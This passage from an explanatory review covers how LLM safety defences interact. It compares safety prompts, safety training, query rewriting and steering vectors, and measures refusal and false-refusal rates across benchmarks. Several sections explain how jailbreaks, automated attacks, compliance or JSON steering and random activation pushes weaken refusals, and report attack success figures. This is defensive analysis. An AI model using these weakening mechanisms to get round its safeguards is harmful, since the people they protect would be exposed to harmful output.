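distance change = distance between harmful and harmless queries with the defence − the same distance without it

They calculated the mean shift separately for harmful and harmless queries. The "distance" compares the two full distributions of refusal probabilities, for instance by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

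Suppose a defence raises the refusal probability of every harmful query from 0.4 to 0.7 and that of every harmless one from 0.1 to 0.4. The mean shift is 0.3 for both groups, so the gap between them stays the same. The team calls this a *safety shift*. If the harmless queries had stayed at 0.1, the gap would have grown, which the team calls *harmfulness discrimination*.

Safety prompts and safety training both mostly produced the shift, which fits what Zheng and colleagues saw in the hidden states of prompted models. Query rewriting mostly moved the groups apart, and noise had little effect. The same patterns appeared in three other image models and in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B.

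*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) suggests why training has this effect. Training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes them. Refusals can therefore spread to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In its experiments, safety fine-tuning raised the defence success rate of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B above 90 per cent, but the models then rejected more than 20 per cent of prompts that only seemed toxic.

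A model's predictions about its own refusals are an imperfect guide to what it does. Across the defences, the rank correlation between predicted and actual refusals of harmful queries was only 0.59, so the answers LLaVA wrote are better evidence.

### Prompt and training together

For safety training, the team fine-tuned LLaVA on 2,000 examples from the safety dataset SPA-VL, mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples. The most effective of their three safety prompts was a *demonstration prompt*, which contains six sample exchanges, half of them refusals.

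On MOSSBench, whose harmless queries look risky, the undefended 7B model refused 14 per cent of harmful queries and answered 97 per cent of harmless ones. With the demonstration prompt alone, the figures were 37 and 95 per cent, and with fine-tuning alone they were 50 and 88 per cent. With both, it refused 65 per cent of harmful queries but answered only 77 per cent of harmless ones.

The table instead shows failure rates as percentages, so lower is better. MM-SafetyBench, a second test, hides the harmful words in the image. The expected values are new calculations.

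| Failure, test and model | Neither | Prompt | Training | Both | Expected if ratios multiply | Expected if log-odds add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answered, MOSSBench, 7B | 86 | 63 | 50 | 35 | 37 | 22 |
| Harmful answered, MOSSBench, 13B | 70 | 48 | 51 | 33 | 35 | 29 |
| Harmful answered, MM-SafetyBench, 7B | 94 | 85 | 80 | 40 | 72 | 59 |
| Harmful answered, MM-SafetyBench, 13B | 90 | 75 | 87 | 44 | 73 | 69 |
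| Harmless refused, MOSSBench, 7B | 3 | 5 | 12 | 23 | 20 | 19 |
| Harmless refused, MOSSBench, 13B | 4 | 8 | 12 | 30 | 24 | 22 |
| Harmless refused, MM-SafetyBench, 7B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Harmless refused, MM-SafetyBench, 13B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

On MOSSBench, the combined effect of the safety prompt and safety training on the 7B model was almost exactly what the ratio rule predicts (63 × 50 / 86 = 37), but 13 points smaller than the log-odds rule predicts.

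Neither safeguard did much alone on MM-SafetyBench, but together they more than halved the share of harmful queries that the 7B model answered, a surprising result that easily beat both predictions. The study paired two of its safety prompts with two training-based defences, and all four pairs beat both predictions on this test in both model sizes.

A threshold could explain this. Suppose the model refuses a query when some internal score rises above zero, and most of the harmful queries score −3. If each safeguard adds 2, either one alone leaves those queries at −1, but both together raise them to 1, so the model refuses.

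Another possible explanation is the way refusals were scored. An answer counted as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I am sorry". Fine-tuning on SPA-VL mostly teaches a model to discuss safety, so the model may decline without using such a phrase. All three refusals in the demonstration prompt begin with "I'm sorry". Adding the prompt may therefore have increased the number of refusals counted partly by changing the wording of answers that were already safe. Using a judge that reads the whole answer could settle this.

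The effect also depends on the test. On JailbreakV-28K, which mixes several kinds of jailbreak, the 7B model refused 31 per cent of harmful queries with neither safeguard, 42 per cent with the prompt, 57 per cent with training and 71 per cent with both. If the separate gains from the prompt and training added up in log-odds, the refusal rate with both would be 68 per cent.

False refusals exceeded both predictions by only small margins (on MOSSBench, one point is two or three queries), but they did so in all four comparisons. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a similar problem in a stack of seven safeguards that included a safety prompt but no safety training. They calculated a false refusal rate of 60 per cent from the separate safeguards but measured 83 per cent for the whole stack.

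### Paying for safety with false refusals

If two safeguards only make the model more likely to refuse, the second offers a worse trade-off than the first between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Suppose the model initially refuses a typical harmful request 50 per cent of the time and a typical harmless one 1.8 per cent of the time, which are log-odds of 0 and −4, and each safeguard adds 2 to both log-odds.

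| Safeguards | Harmful request refused (%) | Harmless request refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1.8 |
| One | 88 | 12 |
| Two | 98 | 50 |

The first safeguard raises refusals of harmful queries by 38 points and false refusals by 10. Adding the second raises refusals of harmful queries by only 10 more points and false refusals by 38, even though the two effects add exactly in log-odds. The 13B model shows a milder version of this pattern on MOSSBench, where adding training to the demonstration prompt raised refusals of harmful queries from 52 to 67 per cent and cut answers to harmless ones from 92 to 70 per cent.

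A developer could get the same larger shift by strengthening a single safeguard. Long and colleagues provide a rough check of this, because they also tested training without the 5,000 ordinary examples. That training alone made the 7B model refuse 58 per cent of harmful MOSSBench queries and answer 78 per cent of harmless ones. With the prompt and training together, the model refused 65 per cent and answered 77 per cent. That is slightly better, but with 196 harmful queries the difference could be due to chance. The combination has a much clearer advantage on MM-SafetyBench, where the model refused 60 per cent of harmful queries, compared with 24 per cent for training alone, and answered 90 per cent of harmless ones, compared with 96 per cent. The scoring problem, if real, would exaggerate this advantage.

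DPO training, by contrast, raised the 7B model's refusals of harmful MOSSBench queries from 14 to 28 per cent without reducing its answers to harmless ones. DPO works through small changes spread across many neurons. The study didn't combine it with a prompt.

Query rewriting ought to be a better partner for a safety prompt, because it moves harmful and harmless queries apart. In one version, the model first states the intention behind a query, then answers with that statement in view. (The paper's labels are confusing here. It calls a pair of defences with the same mechanism "inter-mechanism" and a pair with different mechanisms "intra-mechanism", the reverse of what the prefixes suggest.)

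The table gives results for the 7B model, in per cent. The safety prompt here tells the model to act responsibly and check the image for signs of harm.

| Defence | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | 32 | 96 | 12 | 96 |
| Rewriting | 20 | 99 | 7 | 98 |
| Prompt and rewriting | 51 | 86 | 36 | 97 |
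| Training | 50 | 88 | 20 | 95 |
| Training and rewriting | 43 | 78 | 28 | 97 |

On MM-SafetyBench, adding rewriting to the prompt tripled refusals of harmful queries with no drawback, as the theory predicts. On MOSSBench, it raised the prompt's false refusals from 4 to 14 per cent, even though rewriting alone had lowered them. Adding rewriting to training made results worse on both benchmarks. A defence's mechanism alone therefore does not reliably predict how it will behave when combined with another, at least for harmless queries that look dangerous.

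### Evidence from newer text models

LLaVA-1.5 is an old model with weak safeguards, and newer text-only evidence is more limited. Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences against 19 attacks in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, which they present as the first systematic study of defence combinations. The study covers safety prompts and input and output filters, but not safety training.

A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety comes closer. It compared DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with little safety training, with RealSafe-R1-8B, a related model with a lot. The experimenter tested each model under eight conditions, covering no system prompt and every combination of three prompts. The first prompt was a few sentences asking for helpfulness and harmlessness, the second listed eight general principles, and the third gave about thirty lines of specific rules. Each run used 200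 toxic requests, 150 harmless requests that sound risky, 50 harder ones of the same kind and 100 general knowledge questions. The experimenter repeated each run three times with new samples.

Every prompt greatly increased the less-trained model's refusals of toxic requests. With a suitable prompt, its refusal rate on these requests came within 5 per cent of the safety-trained model's, and it had about half as many false refusals on the harder harmless requests and between a tenth and a fifth as many on the others. Prompts changed the safety-trained model's false refusals much less. It refused 98 to 100 per cent of the harder harmless requests, which left almost no room for an increase.

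This suggests that a good prompt can replace some kinds of safety training, but the two models differ in more than their training because they are built on different base models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The results also varied a lot between runs. When the experimenter gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already had their developers' safety training, they refused both toxic and harmless requests more often.

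RealSafe's extreme caution isn't an inevitable result of safety training either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares ways of writing the training answers for Llama-3.1-8B. Trained on 1,024 safety examples that only stated a refusal, the model answered 24 per cent of XSTest's safe questions. When the examples gave the reasons for refusing but left out the refusal itself, it answered 71 per cent. In both cases it complied with at most 3 per cent of harmful requests. The second model is much more usable, but it also answers many more safe questions that an added safety prompt could make it refuse.

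The most recent set of four conditions comes from *PsychoSafe* by Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), who wanted Qwen3.5-27B to refuse requests about topics such as suicide and violence in a supportive way, with advice and referrals to professional help. They wrote a long safety prompt and, separately, fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 examples without the prompt.

On 500 new requests about the same topics, the prompt had little effect on the fine-tuned model. A judge model gave the refusals an overall score of 71.9 out of 100 with neither safeguard, 92.0 with the prompt, 82.7 with fine-tuning and 82.0 with both. Combining the safeguards was therefore worse than using the prompt alone. Fine-tuning had taught the model to refuse every time, but with a generic crisis response, and the prompt's instructions to adapt to the user's situation no longer helped. Barmina and colleagues warn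 that their narrow training data may be responsible, so other training might leave the model more responsive to the prompt.

On XSTest, the prompt still had an effect after fine-tuning:

| Condition | Unsafe questions refused (%) | Safe questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.0 | 13.2 |
| Prompt | 78.5 | 24.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.0 | 3.6 |
| Both | 26.5 | 9.2 |
| Expected if log-odds add | 34 | 7 |

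With both the safety prompt and fine-tuning, the model refused fewer unsafe questions and more safe ones than expected, but the test had 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions, so both differences could be due to chance. More seriously, fine-tuning made the model refuse far fewer unsafe questions outside its training topics, and adding the prompt recovered only a small part of that loss. Yet the same fine-tuned model complied with none of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk. The two tests use different judges and count different things as a refusal, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

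### Training with or without the prompt

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao et al., 2024) found that including the safety prompt during fine-tuning can be a serious mistake. This goes against the usual advice in machine learning, which is to train a model under the conditions in which it will be used.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on school maths problems because even harmless fine-tuning can erode a model's earlier safety training. They then gave it 400 direct harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers to which GPT-4 gave its highest harmfulness rating, with the official LLaMA-2 safety prompt present or absent during fine-tuning and during testing.

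| Fine-tuning | Tested without the prompt | Tested with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| Maths, without the prompt | 11.00 | 1.08 |
| Maths, with the prompt | 6.83 | 18.08 |

Adding the safety prompt in use removed nine tenths of the harmful answers from a model fine-tuned without it, but nearly tripled them in a model fine-tuned with it, a crossover interaction. Switching to a different safety prompt after training didn't solve the problem. The recommended approach is to leave the prompt out of training and add it in use. This reduced ability only slightly, with the model solving 30.0 per cent of maths problems, compared with 33.5 per cent when the prompt was present throughout.

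The reversal doesn't occur in every model. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on maths with the prompt, it gave harmful answers to 36 per cent of requests when tested without the prompt and 27 per cent when tested with it. The prompt still helped, but far less than before fine-tuning, when it cut the rate from 27 per cent to below 1 per cent.

Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand the cause. A plausible one is that the model learns what kind of answer usually follows the prompt. If thousands of helpful maths solutions follow it, the prompt becomes a signal to help, regardless of its wording.

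They also tested safety training by mixing 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses into the maths data. This nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, leaving little for a prompt to improve. A harder test used 100 maths-style problems that turn into a harmful request at the end. When the prompt was absent from training, the model gave harmful answers to 22 per cent of these with neither safeguard, 14 per cent with the safety examples, 5 per cent with the prompt and 4 per cent with both. The ratio rule predicts 3 per cent for both, so the gains roughly added up, though each figure comes from one training run. When the prompt was present throughout training, it no longer helped the model trained with safety examples, which gave harmful answers to 12 per cent of the problems with the prompt and 10 per cent without it.

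Including a prompt in training may still work if it accompanies only the safety examples. Lyu and colleagues describe a method from the same period that attaches a secret prompt to the safety examples, leaves it off the rest of the training data, and adds it again during use. The model learns to associate the prompt with caution. That would make the prompt and the training work better together, but the model might also be less safe whenever the prompt is missing.

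## When an internal change weakens other protections

An internal change can do what its developer wanted and still make a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. In the PsychoSafe experiment, fine-tuning on one set of topics reduced refusals on others. Adding a steering vector can have the same side effect, even when the vector has no obvious connection to safety.

### Ordinary steering, fewer refusals

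*Who's asking?* (2024) provided early evidence that steering a model's representation of its user can change how readily it answers harmful requests. Steering against refusal made the model answer slightly more of these requests, but instructing it to comply did not.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in six chat models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion weights. They used Contrastive Activation Addition to build vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and added them at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, both directly and with two simple jailbreaks. A judge model decided which answers were harmful, and the *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that got a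 harmful answer.

Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, the change often exceeded 30 points and ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. Vectors towards sycophancy and openness generally raised the rate, as one might expect from traits that make a model more agreeable. A vector towards coordinating with other AIs lowered it, which is harder to explain. A developer who subtracts that vector to make a model less willing to coordinate with other AIs could therefore accidentally weaken its refusals.

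In the Qwen models, a self-awareness vector that raised attack success also reduced false refusals of harmless requests. A vector towards opposing LGBTQ rights lowered attack success but sharply increased false refusals.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested vectors that a company might add to make a product more useful. To make models more compliant, they built one vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. They built another with Stolfo and colleagues' method to make models answer in JSON. Compliance steering reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2 to 0 per cent, but raised the attack success rate on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench from 2 to 38.5 per cent. In Llama-2-7B, JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON from 61 to 74 per cent and the attack success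 rate from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

The JSON result is more surprising than the compliance result, since the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON result is also less certain, because the size of the effect depends on the classifier used to measure it. On harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, JSON steering reduced Gemma-7B's refusals by 15 points according to one classifier and by 5 according to another.

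Developers who steer a model away from false refusals have the most obvious reason to check that it still refuses harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé tested five such steering methods on four models, and included refusals of harmful requests in the training examples so that the vectors would preserve them. The table shows percentages before and after steering with the simplest method, a difference of means.

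| Model | Risky-sounding harmless requests answered | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

On ordinary harmful requests, three models lost 2 to 8 points and Gemma gained 4. When Goyal and Daumé put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests, all four models lost at least 15 points. Scores for general knowledge and maths barely changed.

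### Amplification, or a different starting point?

Li et al. and Xiong et al. both describe steering as amplifying attacks. But the same shift in log-odds changes the attack success rate by more percentage points once a jailbreak has raised that rate from near zero towards 50%.

This explains much of the difference between the two Llama models' safety drops on ordinary and jailbroken requests in the table. Steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety by 4 points on ordinary requests and by 28 with jailbreaks, but the drops are much closer in log-odds, at about 0.9 and 1.2. For Llama-3.2-3B, they are 1.0 and 1.2. Qwen's drop was clearly larger with jailbreaks even in log-odds. Gemma became slightly safer on ordinary requests but less safe on jailbroken ones, and changing the scale can't remove that reversal.

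Xiong and colleagues also report all four conditions for compliance steering and an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request in response to the model's answers. In one set of runs on Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 4 per cent with neither, 36 with steering alone, 73 with the attack alone and 93 with both. Steering therefore added 32 percentage points without the attack and 20 with it. If the two effects on the log-odds added, the rate with both would be 97 per cent, slightly higher than the observed 93. Steering had a larger proportional effect with the attack on the share of requests that did *not* get a harmful answer, cutting it by three quarters (from 27 to 7 per cent), compared with a third without the attack (from 96 to 64). The description of steering as a "force multiplier" is therefore right for proportional cuts in that share, but not for percentage points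 or log-odds.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

The best-supported explanation is that many steering vectors happen to point partly away from the refusal direction. Li and colleagues estimated this direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They then calculated the *cosine similarity* between each steering vector and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

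In every model except the smallest, Qwen 3B, this similarity predicted how steering changed the attack success rate under one of the jailbreaks, explaining at least 85 per cent of the variation between vectors. Qwen 3B showed no relationship. In Qwen 32B, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would raise the attack success rate by about 19 points more per unit of steering strength than a perpendicular one. In Llama-2-7B, the difference would be under 4 points.

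Li and colleagues infer that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, but I'm not sure the figures show that. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length, so the steeper slopes may partly reflect longer vectors in the larger models. The regressions also have few data points, since the reported statistics imply about nine vectors per model.

To test whether the overlap causes the damage, the team removed it. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

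v(corrected) = v − (v · r) × r

For example, if r is (1, 0) and v is (−2, 3), the corrected vector is (0, 3), which has no component along r. In the five larger models, the correction reduced the average size of the change in attack success, whether up or down, by only 15 to 25 per cent. Under the jailbreak that dictates how an answer begins, the average change in Qwen 14B fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

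These two results are hard to reconcile if the overlap is the whole cause, because removing it should then have removed nearly all of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies more than one dimension, or that later layers recreate the removed component. In either case, the similarity would be a good indicator of the damage but account for only part of it. Some of the smaller remaining changes may also be noise, because they amount to only a few requests in a hundred.

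### Activations outside their usual range

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random vectors can weaken refusal. Overlap with the refusal direction can't explain this, because in a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction. One possible explanation, which extends Xu and colleagues' account of strong steering, is that a large enough push takes activations out of their familiar range, and refusal breaks down before fluency does.

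The experiments by Cao, Lou and colleagues are compatible with this. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, averaged the resulting change in activations over 6,000 programming requests, and added that average to the original model's activations. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, although the vector came from programming alone. As they increased the strength, harmful answers became more common, then declined as the text degenerated. They counted a harmful answer only if it was also coherent, so over a range of strengths the model still writes well but refuses much less.

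That vector came from a model trained to do something unsafe, so it may carry a harmful tendency of its own. The random vectors are better evidence for the range explanation. A more direct test would compare vectors that move activations equally far from their usual range but differ in how much they overlap with refusal.

The decline at high strengths also complicates measurement, because a model whose answers have degraded can appear safer. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), removing the refusal direction from a small LLaMA model seemed to make it safer, but 9 of its 40 answers were repetitive or off-topic, compared with 1 before the intervention.

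### Harmful requests that look harmless

Jailbreaks can change how a model represents a request internally. When Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen-2.5-7B's activations at layer 20, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without one did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will therefore also make it more willing to answer jailbroken ones. This would explain why including harmful requests without jailbreaks in the training examples did not protect against jailbreaks.

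The plot shows only two dimensions and doesn't establish a cause. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing requests along the harmfulness direction did not always lead to refusal. A model might therefore represent a request as harmful internally and still answer it.

Xiong and colleagues argue that steering itself can have a similar disguising effect. They projected Llama-3-8B's activations onto a two-dimensional map and drew a line between harmful and harmless requests. Compliance steering moved 61 per cent of the harmful requests across the line, and JSON steering moved 58 per cent. But compliance steering reduced refusals on SORRY-Bench from 86 per cent to 30 per cent, as measured by one classifier, while JSON steering reduced them only to 83 per cent. If crossing the line stopped the model from refusing, the two vectors should have reduced refusals by similar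 amounts.

Their evidence about the first words of an answer is more convincing. They ran the original and steered models on the same 125 harmful answers and compared the models' next-token probabilities. The gap was largest over the first few tokens and then shrank quickly. A model's opening words often determine whether it refuses or answers, and an answer that opens with a JSON bracket has already skipped the usual apology. The instruction to reply with a single letter, which suppressed refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, may have worked similarly.

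None of these experiments involved neuron dampening, but some of the neurons that AURA turns down may help a model recognise harmful requests. A developer who adds AURA to a chat model should therefore test refusals with and without jailbreaks, even if the only aim is to reduce toxicity.

### Repairing the vector

Removing the refusal component from a vector meant to reduce false refusals limits the loss of safety but doesn't prevent it. Goyal and Daumé tested this with partial orthogonalisation, one of their five methods. With jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B's safety still fell from 55 to 30 per cent, and the other three models lost 9 to 12 points. These losses were smaller than with the plain difference of means, but the gains on harmless requests were also smaller in every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

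Xiong and colleagues had more success by changing the examples behind the vector. They paired 50 harmless instructions with compliant openings and 50 harmful ones with refusals, then extracted a single direction from the mixture. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, in per cent:

| Steering | No attack | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 73 |
| Compliance vector | 36 | 93 |
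| Vector from mixed examples | 5 | 76 |

The new vector almost eliminated the side effect and still cut refusals of harmless requests from 2 per cent to 1. That benefit is very small, and a vector that did almost nothing would produce similar figures. A model with many false refusals would be a better test. Goyal and Daumé also mixed in refusals of harmful requests, and their vectors still failed under jailbreaks.

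Conditional steering limits the damage only if its condition recognises disguised requests. A method that steers the model towards compliance whenever a request looks harmless may also steer it towards complying with a well-disguised harmful request. Developers can tune the condition or the vector on known jailbreaks, but Goyal and Daumé point out that this may not protect against new ones.

Another option is to restore the refusal direction. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* tested this on small models trained to imitate larger ones without the usual formatting around each conversation. Adding the original model's refusal direction lowered attack success in all three model families, though the test used only 40 requests.

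A safety prompt might also restore some of the lost refusals, but none of the three main studies tried one. Compliance steering raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3-8B from 2 to 38.5 per cent, an increase of about 3.4 in log-odds. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the official LLaMA-2 prompt lowered the log-odds of compliance by about 4.1 in orca-2 and 2.0 in mistral-instruct-v0.1. The scoring differs, so the comparison is rough, but a prompt that kept its full effect under steering could reverse much of the increase. The prompt may well lose some of that effect, because compliance steering pushes directly against the refusals it encourages.

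### Editing, unlearning and compression

If one internal change can weaken a model's safety training, it can also weaken another internal change. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) measured how three kinds of change affect one another. *Knowledge editing* corrects particular facts, *unlearning* removes hazardous knowledge, and *compression* makes a model cheaper to run by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or storing them less precisely (quantisation). They tested 417 combinations of ten methods, mainly on Llama-3-8B, and applied each pair in both orders.

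They scored the pairs in two ways. For a single choice of settings, and with success running from 0 to 1, the measures are

order-free error = 1 − success in the better order

order sensitivity = | success with A first − success with B first |

(The paper's formula uses the worse order, but the description and the reported values match the better one.) For example, when the team edited facts by fine-tuning and also applied an unlearning method called gradient difference, the error was 0.01 and the sensitivity 0.67, so the edits succeeded 99 per cent of the time in one order and 32 per cent in the other. With a different unlearning method, RMU, the error was 0.00 and the sensitivity 0.01.

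Compression was the most disruptive of the three interventions, weakening edits and often making unlearning harder. Pruning before editing generally worked better than the reverse, while unlearning generally worked better before compression. With quantisation, the best order for editing depended on the method. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, reflected little of this. For one pair of pruning and editing methods, switching the order changed edit success by 24 points but left the MMLU score almost unchanged.

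Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not test prompts or measure toxicity or refusal. Their two measures also don't compare a pair of methods with its expected combined effect, so a method that performs badly alone will have a high order-free error in any pair, even if the other method doesn't affect it. But the idea of measuring the effect of order carries over to safety prompts, once it is clear what order would mean there.

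### Order when one safeguard is a prompt

The model processes the safety prompt anew in every conversation, with the internal change already in place, so a developer can't choose which to apply first, as one can with pruning and editing. The developer can choose whether the prompt is present when selecting the neurons, building the vector or training the weights. For training, Lyu and colleagues found that this choice could turn a helpful safety prompt into a harmful one.

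The most direct test for steering comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of two-option questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour in question. They then built vectors under one prompt and applied them under another. Their measure of transfer is

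relative steerability = effect of a vector built under another prompt / effect of a vector built under this prompt

where the effect is the change in log-odds per unit of steering strength. If a vector built without the prompt adds 1.5 to the log-odds and one built with the prompt adds 2, the relative steerability is 0.75.

Vectors transferred reasonably well, but on average steering worked less well under a new prompt than in the original setting, particularly in Qwen. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the two prompts, so a safety prompt that changes the model's behaviour a great deal is the most likely to need its own vector. Steering could be unreliable even under the original prompt. For several behaviours, it shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

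Later work also suggests that the prompt used to build a vector matters less, on average, than one might expect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built vectors with seven types of prompt. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no type consistently worked better than the others. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the effect of steering Gemma-3 12B depended mainly on the questions the vector was applied to, rather than the questions used to build it.

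Neither of these papers concerns refusal, where at least one intervention has clearly failed. The vector for Qwen3-1.7B could not restore refusals once neutral instructions surrounded the request. *COSMIC* (2025) comes close to testing a prompt and an intervention together on refusal. It used a system prompt that makes the model refuse everything while choosing a refusal direction and, in a separate setting, also while constructing candidate directions. But it removed the prompt before the final test, and a developer combining safeguards would keep it.

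For neuron dampening, there seems to be no published test. Suau and colleagues selected AURA's neurons using bare sentences, then applied the same dampening under all 23 prompts. Suppose a neuron has an AUROC of 0.8 on bare sentences, so AURA multiplies its response by 0.4. If a safety prompt reduces the neuron's response to toxic text, its AUROC with the prompt in place might be only 0.65, and the factor would be 0.7. Selecting with the prompt present would then dampen the neuron less, which might interfere less with the prompt. It would also leave the model less protected when a user overrides the prompt, which is when the internal change is needed.

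An experimenter could settle this by selecting neurons or building vectors both ways, then testing each version with the safety prompt, without it and under a hostile prompt. The design used in *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of responses to messages about suicide, could help show whether a prompt and a vector work through the same direction. The study measures how far written guidance moves a model's activations along the refusal direction, reproduces that shift without the guidance, and cancels it with the guidance in place. If reproducing the shift changed refusals as much as the prompt did, and cancelling it undid the prompt's effect, the prompt would be working mainly along that direction, and a refusal vector would largely duplicate the prompt's effect.
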